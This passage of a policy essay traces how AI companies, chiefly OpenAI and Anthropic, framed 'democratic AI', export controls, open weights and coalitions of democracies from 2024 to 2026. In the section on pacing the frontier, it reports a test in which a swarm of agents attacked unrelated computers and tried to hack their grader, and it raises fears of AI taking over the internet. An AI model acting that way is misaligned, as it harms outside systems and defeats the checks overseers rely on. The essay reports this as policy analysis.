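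The language became harsher two months later, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) opened OpenAI's reply of 13 March by quoting Trump's order on AI dominance. He wanted the plan to ensure that American-led AI "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He promised "a brighter future for all Americans" and returned to AI that "benefits everyone" only at the end.

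DeepSeek's R1 had appeared that January, and Lehane took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over user data. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Its free availability worried him, whereas Altman had expected authoritarian governments to keep the benefits of AI to themselves.

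His proposal on exports kept the three tiers of Biden's diffusion rule but changed their purpose. He asked the government to begin with the "total addressable market", a business term for everyone who might buy a product. He defined this as the whole world except China and its few allies. The countries in this market that preferred to build on "democratic rails" made up the "serviceable addressable market". Countries in the top tier would commit to democratic AI principles and present a low risk of letting chips reach China. The middle tier would contain only countries with a record of failing to prevent this. China and a small group of aligned countries would get no access to democratic AI systems.

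A country could reach the top tier by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". Lehane did not require elections, and he left the US government to set out the principles. He also asked the government to remove the caps on how much computing power top-tier countries could buy. His plan would have given far more countries easy access than Biden's did, and it would have given OpenAI far more customers.

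Lehane counted some of the laws in democratic countries among China's advantages. State legislators in the United States had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he thought they would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. He made the same complaint about European copyright rules that let authors opt out of AI training. He wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies could not, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

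So "democratic AI" needed protection from some decisions by elected legislators. Lehane could answer that legislatures make mistakes and that he was asking another elected body, Congress, to correct them. He acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws. The copyright argument is harder to defend this way, because it applies to any law that burdens American developers more than Chinese ones, however popular or fair.

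In June 2025, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* applied the same reasoning to energy. OpenAI noted that China had approved ten nuclear reactors in the previous year, and it proposed an American reserve of computing power modelled on the strategic oil reserve. In the foreword, Lehane asked the European Union to be ambitious about its planned data centres, because he wanted the United States and its allies to work together to spread AI built on democratic principles. More specifically, OpenAI wanted AI around the world to run on "American rather than PRC technology".

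OpenAI also argued that everyone should benefit from AI because AI systems learn from what society has made, so everyone has contributed to what they produce. But the proposals that followed were much more local. They included training for people near OpenAI's American data centres, and trusts that would pay nearby communities a share of the profits, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. People elsewhere whose work helped train the models would receive nothing from these trusts.

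### What OpenAI dropped and kept in 2026

By April 2026 OpenAI had changed its description of the main danger. In a new statement of principles, Altman again described two possible futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He put "democratization" first among five principles and defined it as resisting AI's potential to concentrate power "in the hands of the few". He wanted the most important decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by laboratories alone.

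heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) took the new principles partly as a response to criticism that OpenAI was already facing. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) compared them with the 2018 Charter and found less emphasis on AGI as a separate goal. Two of the Charter's strongest commitments are missing. Altman does not repeat that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, or promise to stop competing with a safer project that is closer to AGI. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

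OpenAI (2026) applied these principles in a public policy agenda on 3 June. The agenda restated the all-humanity mission and named no rival country. It said democracies would play an "essential role" in widening access and reducing risks, and the United States would lead in setting international standards. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, promised in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", with no exception for people in China. They also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow AI development when necessary, partly because commercial and national competition is hard to escape.

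| Text | Who should benefit | What threatens this |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | "the most people possible" | authoritarian governments and movements |
| OpenAI's Blueprint, January 2025 | "everyone" | "autocrats", above all the Chinese Communist Party |
| Lehane's submission, March 2025 | "everyone" and "all Americans" | the Chinese Communist Party, and excessive regulation |
| OpenAI's energy paper, June 2025 | "everyone" | China's "autocratic version of AI" |
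| Altman's principles, April 2026 | "all of humanity" | "a small handful of companies" |
| Altman and Pachocki's plan, June 2026 | "everyone on Earth" | power in "a few companies, governments, or individuals" |

The 2026 texts in the table do not mention the race that America must win, the Chinese Communist Party or the "democratic rails". OpenAI still supported building data centres on a huge scale, but Altman now justified it by saying it would lower costs and bring universal prosperity. Some of the older language remains. In a security paper for its partner-country programme, OpenAI states its mission to benefit all of humanity and includes a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among three principles for advancing that mission.

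The difference in audience may explain part of the change. Lehane was writing to the Trump administration and asking for favours, whereas Altman wrote his principles for the public. But audience can't explain all of it, because the June 2026 agenda is also a policy paper and covers many of the same subjects.

The word "democratic" also took on more meanings. In 2024 and 2025 it mostly described a group of countries and the AI they built. In 2026, "democratization" covered both access to AI and control over decisions about it, which Seger and colleagues had warned can conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) uses the word to refer to whether governments that use AI remain accountable. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* adds that official reviewers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a government's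 decision. This use of the word is more demanding because it sets a standard for democracies as well as for their enemies.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* reported that Altman still presented the contest over AI as one between democracies and authoritarian governments in the summer of 2026. But he increasingly described it as a conflict between liberty and concentrated control, whether by companies or governments. In February he had warned against leaving advanced AI to a single company or nation, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026). In July he named control by a single company as one of his biggest fears, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*.

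Altman connected these fears in an August interview, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He said that people who are terrified of losing control of AI might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and so hand power to a few. SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic. Altman's warning also applies to OpenAI, which is one of the few companies that could end up with that power.

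### Google, Meta, Palantir and Nvidia

Other companies adopted parts of this language for different purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights.

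OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in October 2024, with "fairness" in place of "equality". Both companies used the sentence to help explain their work with defence and intelligence agencies. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A company can believe that democracies should lead and still refuse to build weapons for them, as Google had for almost seven years, so that belief alone doesn't justify Google's change of policy.

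In November 2024, Meta made an exception for democracies to its ban on military use of its open-weight Llama models. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use the models, and Meta soon extended this to close allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia. Clegg argued that the democratic world would be better off if American open models became more popular than Chinese ones.

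A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers connected to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the researchers did not have permission. Its new policy changed which armed forces had permission, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could still use them. If the point of a coalition of democracies is to have something its rivals don't, it is therefore hard to combine with open weights.

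Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, has the least to reconcile with its past statements because it never pledged to benefit all of humanity. Before listing its shares in 2020, it told investors that working with the Chinese Communist Party was inconsistent with its culture and mission. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), its chief executive Alex Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argued that Silicon Valley owed its success to the United States and had a duty to help defend it. They complained that talented engineers had spent too long on consumer apps.

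Nvidia and OpenAI both said they wanted American leadership, but they disagreed about American chip controls. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for strict controls on China to continue. Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the controls had failed because they had cost Nvidia much of the Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to build their own chips. He wanted the world's developers, including those in China, to keep building on American hardware. Huang measured leadership by the share of the world that uses American chips, while OpenAI also considered how far American models were ahead of Chinese ones.

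### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The disagreement became public in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a model that was free to download and rivalled the best American ones. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Trump's advisers were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and protect the American lead.

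On 24 July Huang came out against a ban and shared an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its signatories included Meta, Microsoft, the search company Perplexity and the coding company Replit. Huang wrote that open models strengthen cybersecurity, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty", meaning a country can run its own AI without depending on a foreign supplier. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, thought a ban would set an awful precedent, and he welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models.

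Reports differ on whether OpenAI signed an industry letter backing American open models. The Next Web described it as absent, but Forlini found it on a longer list of signatories that Microsoft published with the letter, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* also counts it among them. OpenAI may have joined after the first version appeared. The day before, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had avoided opposing a ban outright but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". In March 2025 Lehane had wanted the countries in his top tier to ban Chinese models that threatened security or privacy.

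Anthropic refused to sign. On 27 July Amodei explained that he did not want a ban either, which he considered protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned about three other matters:

- exports of advanced chips to China;
- distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and so copies some of its abilities cheaply;
- the lack of mandatory safety tests, which he wanted for open and closed models alike.

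Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access to powerful models helps cybersecurity defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. Either could be true. Defenders can use an open model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, but they have to repair all the important ones, while an attacker may need only one. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

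Neither side in this dispute defended a ban, and both could claim to be protecting democracies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on 28 July that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future. Axios interpreted the dispute as one between people who fear concentrated control and people who fear that dangerous abilities will spread too fast. Either group could call what it wants "democratic AI", because democracies try both to divide power and to protect their citizens from attack.

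Altman tried to satisfy both groups. OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best ones closed. He also said OpenAI's researchers had helped shape "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to develop international tools for slowing AI down. He wanted governments to control those tools so that no single company would decide when to use them.

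### Is it a sales pitch?

Critics have suspected since the day Altman's op-ed appeared that this language serves the companies that use it. Jason Green-Lowe, head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered, in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He thought Altman wanted investments that would help his own business while offering only vague ideas about a future international body. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* considered Altman's worries reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for higher profits.

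Critics made the same complaint about OpenAI's later papers. Maginative's *AI in America* praised much of the Blueprint but objected that OpenAI asked for public resources without making binding promises on safety testing or public oversight. When OpenAI began offering data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT to other governments, Fortune's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world* called the plan "short on details" and "long on rhetoric". In The Next Web's view, the friendly states that would receive American AI were also OpenAI's addressable market, a term Lehane had used in his submission.

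Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, made the more serious charge that OpenAI's lobbying conflicted with its promises of democratic participation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of advanced models and made them liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Altman had also threatened to leave the European Union if OpenAI could not comply with the EU's AI law. Nemitz cited an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that OpenAI and other large companies had helped to weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* similarly answered Altman's appeal to the democratic process by noting that OpenAI had fought legislatures that tried to regulate AI.

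Forlini made the same charge against the whole industry. She was "not buying" what the company leaders said about open models, though she accepted some of their concern was probably genuine. Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, and Replit gains when models are cheap. She suggested OpenAI feared that the government could decide which models it may sell. In June 2026, the Trump administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for security reasons.

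Each company's idea of how democracies should win closely matches its business. Nvidia wants wide sales of chips, Meta has promoted open models, and OpenAI wants data centres and customers in friendly countries. Anthropic sells closed models and would keep the strongest chips scarce. This pattern is good evidence that commercial interests influence the companies' proposals. It is weaker evidence about whether their fear of authoritarian governments is sincere, and no evidence about whether that fear is justified. Beliefs may also shape the businesses, since people who believe that open models are dangerous are more likely to found a company that doesn't release them.

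OpenAI answered some of this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It agreed that no single company should shape the future of AI, and said that companies building the technology had a responsibility to be open about their values and how they lobby. In his April principles, Altman called it "very fair" to criticise every decision OpenAI makes. He acknowledged that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looked strange, and attributed the purchases to his belief in universal prosperity.

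OpenAI's June 2026 agenda is a better answer because outsiders can compare its demands with earlier ones. OpenAI now supports transparency laws for frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and points out that it was the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice. If Nemitz is right that OpenAI helped to weaken that code, signing it was a smaller concession than it seems. OpenAI still wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. But after asking in March 2025 for cooperation with the government to be "purely voluntary", it asked Congress in June 2026 to require federal testing of the most capable models, including its own.

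## What is Amodei's entente of democracies?

Dario Amodei's entente is a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in advanced AI and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition. Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, published the plan in October 2024, less than three months after Altman's op-ed. Altman had written as if a lead for democracies would spread AI's benefits more or less by itself. Amodei gave the leading countries a reason to share those benefits, which they would use to win other countries over and eventually to persuade their rivals to stop competing.

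### The plan of October 2024

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what could go well with "powerful AI". He used the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected it to speed up medicine and help poor countries grow.

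Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy and peace in the way he expected it to favour health. AI can help either side in a conflict. It also seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, so that they could keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

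Amodei called the entente his "current guess" at the best way to do this. The plan has six steps:

1. The democracies secure their supply chain for AI, so that nobody can cut them off from what they need to build it.
2. They scale up quickly, which means training larger models with more compute.
3. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. They use their lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
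5. They offer AI's benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for support. This is the carrot.
6. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off taking the offer.

The last step depends on whether a rival government thinks it is better off competing or giving up. Chip controls reduce its chance of catching up, and the coalition's military strength makes a failed attempt more dangerous. The offer of benefits makes giving up more attractive. Each country that joins the coalition may also leave the rival with one fewer trading partner or source of chips. Amodei thought the democracies might be able to turn even a temporary advantage into a lasting one. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

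But the rulers who would have to accept this bargain may want something other than what is best for their countries. Amodei also wanted democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI as skilled at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. An autocrat who took the offer could gain medicines and economic growth for his country and then lose power. The coalition could promise to leave him alone, but that would mean giving up one of the plan's two purposes. Amodei wrote that balancing carrot and stick would take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

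### What must a country do to receive the benefits?

Under Amodei's proposal, most countries would receive benefits in exchange for supporting "the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Adversaries would have to "give up competing with democracies" to receive "all the benefits".

Neither condition requires a country to hold elections. An autocracy might qualify by supporting the coalition's strategy, at least abroad, while a democracy that wanted to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing might not. But Amodei did not define support. It could mean enforcing the chip controls, voting with the coalition at the United Nations, or letting citizens use AI that their government cannot censor.

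He left the condition for adversaries just as open. "Competing" might refer only to military uses of AI, in which case China could keep its own AI industry. It might also refer to all frontier AI. China would then have to trust the countries that had just isolated it to keep supplying its most advanced technology.

Earlier in the same essay, Amodei discussed AI's benefits without attaching any political condition. He wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for the rest. He hoped that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for the developing world was 20 per cent annual economic growth. He described dignity and equality as promises "that we owe to every human being on earth".

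Amodei did not explain how a debt owed to everyone fits with benefits that countries receive in exchange for support. His wording would allow the coalition to give vaccines to everyone and reserve chips and advanced AI systems for its supporters. That would honour the debt but leave the coalition with less to bargain with. His wording would also allow it to hold back vaccines, which would strengthen its bargaining position, but some people would then go without treatment because of their government's foreign policy.

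### Atoms for Peace and the RAND paper

Amodei thought the offer was "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe had already applied this precedent to AI in July 2024, in *Chips for Peace*. O'Keefe wrote that Eisenhower used America's early lead in nuclear technology to make commitments to promote its good uses and reduce its dangers. He thought the United States and its democratic allies could similarly use a lead in AI to advance security and prosperity around the world.

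Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Countries that received nuclear technology promised to use it peacefully, but they did not have to support a strategy for promoting democracy. Inspectors can also measure how much uranium a country has, but support for a political strategy is a matter of judgement, and in Amodei's plan the coalition would presumably make that judgement.

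The nuclear precedent also includes a failure to keep shared technology in peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, using heavy water from the United States. A general-purpose AI model may be even harder to restrict to peaceful work.

Amodei took the name of his plan from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government. In a footnote, he wrote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same approach. Until it appeared, his readers had only his own outline, which was about a paragraph long. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, credits both Amodei and RAND with the term.

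Not all of RAND's researchers have followed this approach. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six types of strategy and looked for first steps that the United States would not regret under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, wanted the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AGI develops, and explicitly did not offer a plan for winning the race.

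### Chips come first in 2025

Over the next few months Amodei wrote mostly about the first half of his plan. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published the op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal. It told the incoming administration that it could establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". Amodei and Pottinger expected frontier AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by about 2027, and they asked for strong export controls. They opened with the need to preserve American national security, which was a sensible way to approach Trump's advisers but gave other countries even less prominence.

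Later that month, the success of DeepSeek's R1 convinced some people that the chip controls had failed. In an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei argued that R1's success made the controls "even more existentially important". He told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that he wrote it because he thought commentators had mistaken DeepSeek's low costs for a breakthrough. They had not noticed, he said, that the cost of AI had been falling for years. If costs fall for everyone, a company with more chips can still train a better model, so cheaper training does not make the controls pointless.

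Amodei wrote that the controls were for "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". He thought companies in democracies would still need better models than Chinese ones, so he did not see the controls as a way to avoid competition. In a note to the essay, he said he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

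This position is more generous than the one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, because it does not make China's access to the benefits depend on anything China does. But it is hard to put into practice through export controls, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or an army's, and refusing to sell them affects both. Anthropic later stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership.

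Anthropic used both the older and newer language in its statement on the Paris summit of February 2025. It shared the goal of advancing AI "for the benefit of humanity", but thought the summit had missed an opportunity. It first demanded that democratic societies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it to gain "global military dominance". It also called for more attention to security risks and economic disruption, and wanted governments eventually to ensure that "everyone shares in the economic benefits of very powerful AI".

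The statement does not connect these aims the way *Machines of Loving Grace* did. It contains no offer to outsiders and no condition they must meet. "Everyone" could mean every person in the world, but Anthropic was asking national governments to act, and they usually make economic policy for their own residents.

### What if a democracy abuses it?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the dangers of powerful AI. He asked readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, will soon appear somewhere in the world. One of the adviser's five worries would be that a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" could control these people and use them to dominate everyone else.

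Amodei still put China near the top of his concerns. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his view that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and quotes him as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Next he named AI companies, including his own. They control data centres and expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

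He also worried that democracies might use AI against their own citizens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted them to use it for defence but set absolute limits against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic soon had to defend similar limits in a dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei found autonomous weapons a harder case, and worried mainly that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a fleet of drones might simply obey, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

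Under the original plan, the coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, but the same systems could also help a president or general take over a member state. If that state stopped being a democracy, an autocracy would share the coalition's lead.

Amodei also wrote that AI could help "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An autocrat who reads this has more reason to doubt he would be safe after accepting the coalition's offer.

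In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. That seems right about Amodei's aims, but he wrote much less in his October 2024 plan than in the essay about keeping the coalition's own governments in check.

Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", a story of good democracies stopping bad autocracies. It pointed out that Anthropic was supplying AI to the American military while Trump, in its account, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei's limits on surveillance and propaganda do not address this objection, because they protect people inside a democracy and would not stop an elected government from using superior AI against another country.

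### A coalition with entry conditions

Four months later, Anthropic published *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It started from the claim that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in developing and deploying AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules for it. It credited the democracies' large advantage in compute to their own innovation and to American export controls. It said the main task now was to keep this advantage and not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic discussed a lead of 12 to 24 months and supported talks on safety with Chinese experts.

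Amodei gave his most detailed description of the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He disagreed with people who saw AI mainly as a product to spread around the world, a view that Trump's Action Plan and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expressed in different ways. He thought AI would soon be the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He suggested that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

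He wanted the coalition to do six things:

- **Supply chain.** Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries.
- **Risks.** They would use compatible safety rules for AI and work together against misuse, for instance by terrorists trying to make biological weapons.
- **Benefits.** They would spread AI's economic gains faster within the coalition, partly by coordinating how they approve new medicines. Coordination could also help to bring benefits to developing countries.
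- **Defence.** They would protect each other with AI and against their adversaries' AI, and make sure that together they produced enough drones and cyberdefences.
- **Repression.** They would reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards against it.
- **Jobs.** They would coordinate their economic policies if AI caused unemployment that spread across borders.

The terms for outsiders had changed since *Machines of Loving Grace*.

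| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a country must do | Support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, or, if it is an adversary, give up competing | Meet the coalition's standards, including safeguards against AI-powered repression |
| What it receives | A share of AI's benefits | Membership, with access to chips, shared defence and economic benefits |
| What happens if it refuses | Isolation, and a stronger military opponent | No access to the supply chain, and a coalition trying to "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression |

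In 2024, a surveillance state could have earned benefits by supporting the coalition abroad, but under the 2026 condition it would have to change how it treated its own people. The new condition still does not mention elections. Amodei expected democracies to join first, followed by countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world. He promised that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would have to accept limits on surveillance and weapons, but they would do so voluntarily, as countries do when they sign a treaty.

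Members of the entente would have to work together to keep chips from adversaries. A democracy that wanted to trade freely with both the United States and China could not easily join, however well it treated its citizens.

The United States might also fail the test if the coalition applied it strictly. Amodei proposed stopping government agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk, which he said current law allowed. He also proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home and a right to AI advice for anyone facing action by the government. If every member needed similar safeguards, the United States, the country most likely to lead the coalition, would have to change its laws before it qualified. Amodei did not explain who would decide whether it had done enough.

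The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the coalition as a group of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. The Cold War comparison is partly fair, since Amodei does want to keep chips from adversaries. But he also wants members to persuade other countries to join, and their success depends on whether the benefits of joining justify the conditions.

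The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepted Amodei's view of how large the risks are and argued that risks this large required more than a coalition of democracies. It proposed a United Nations process for checking compliance with AI rules, and wanted the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help write the standards. A body with wider legitimacy would be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. The objection is serious because an engineered disease or a runaway AI system could spread from a country outside the coalition to every country in it. But a UN body would need the consent of rival governments, and the institute recognised that its checks would have to work during periods of low trust.

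### Slower, but still ahead

By September 2026, Amodei no longer wanted democracies simply to scale quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The other was a test in July, during which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

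Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could progress unchecked, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models.

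Amodei still wanted to keep China behind. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", because a large lead would give them room to slow down. He therefore returned to his July concerns about chip exports and distillation and backed better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

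The extra time the democracies can gain for safety work before China catches up equals their original lead, however much they slow down. Suppose they are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of China's speed, which stays constant. China then catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a 12-month lead and progress at half speed, that takes 24 months. The democracies make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work.

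Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had discussed in May would cover that, but would be used up by the end. To gain more time or stay ahead afterwards, the democracies would need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported that Amodei set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. It objected that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if China slows down even more, which the chip controls are meant to ensure. But the controls may also make China less willing to agree to anything, since it would be accepting a limit from the country trying to hold it back.

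The newspaper also doubted that anyone could verify one of the higher levels, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei compared the limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles in the 1970s. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. The evaluators whom Amodei wanted inside companies could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

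The early reactions from both governments were poor. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Public statements do not show what either government would accept in private, and within two weeks they had agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. But the original plan depends on rivals finding the coalition's terms attractive, and the Global Times saw them as containment.

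On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei praised the incident channel and restated his third step, that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposed five principles for American legislation, including required risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), one possible rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.

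Amodei again rejected a complete halt to AI development because he believed that AI would bring great benefits, that companies could build it safely, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. So he did not put beating authoritarian states above everything else. He was saying that he would risk letting one get there first rather than build AI that he thought nobody could make safe.

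Critics doubted that his plan was cautious enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Mowshowitz questioned Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and puts pressure on competitors to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objected that Anthropic was also racing to superintelligence and pushing its competitors to go faster. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

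The coalition of democracies faces the same difficulty. It can slow down safely only if it is already well ahead, but getting ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. When Amodei published the November essay, he said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

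## What do the partner-country programmes offer?

Amodei's coalition is only a proposal, but governments can already join three American programmes that spread AI abroad. OpenAI started one of them, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. The US government runs the other two. The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and Pax Silica is meant to secure the supply chains behind them. Together, the three programmes come close to what Altman called "commercial diplomacy" in his 2024 op-ed.

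The programmes promise partners a degree of sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country hosts or controls under its own law. A country can host AI without fully controlling it, for example when a data centre is on its soil but a foreign company controls the model and a foreign government controls the supply of chips.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched its programme on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States that it had announced in January with Trump, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) wrote that many countries had asked for their own Stargates, and that it hoped to spread democratic AI by helping them. It defined democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles", such as people's freedom to direct AI, no government use of AI to amass control, and free competition. These examples closely follow the values in its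 Economic Blueprint of that January, where OpenAI had also ruled out using AI to coerce other states. It believed that following such principles would advance its mission by spreading AI's benefits and discouraging the concentration of power.

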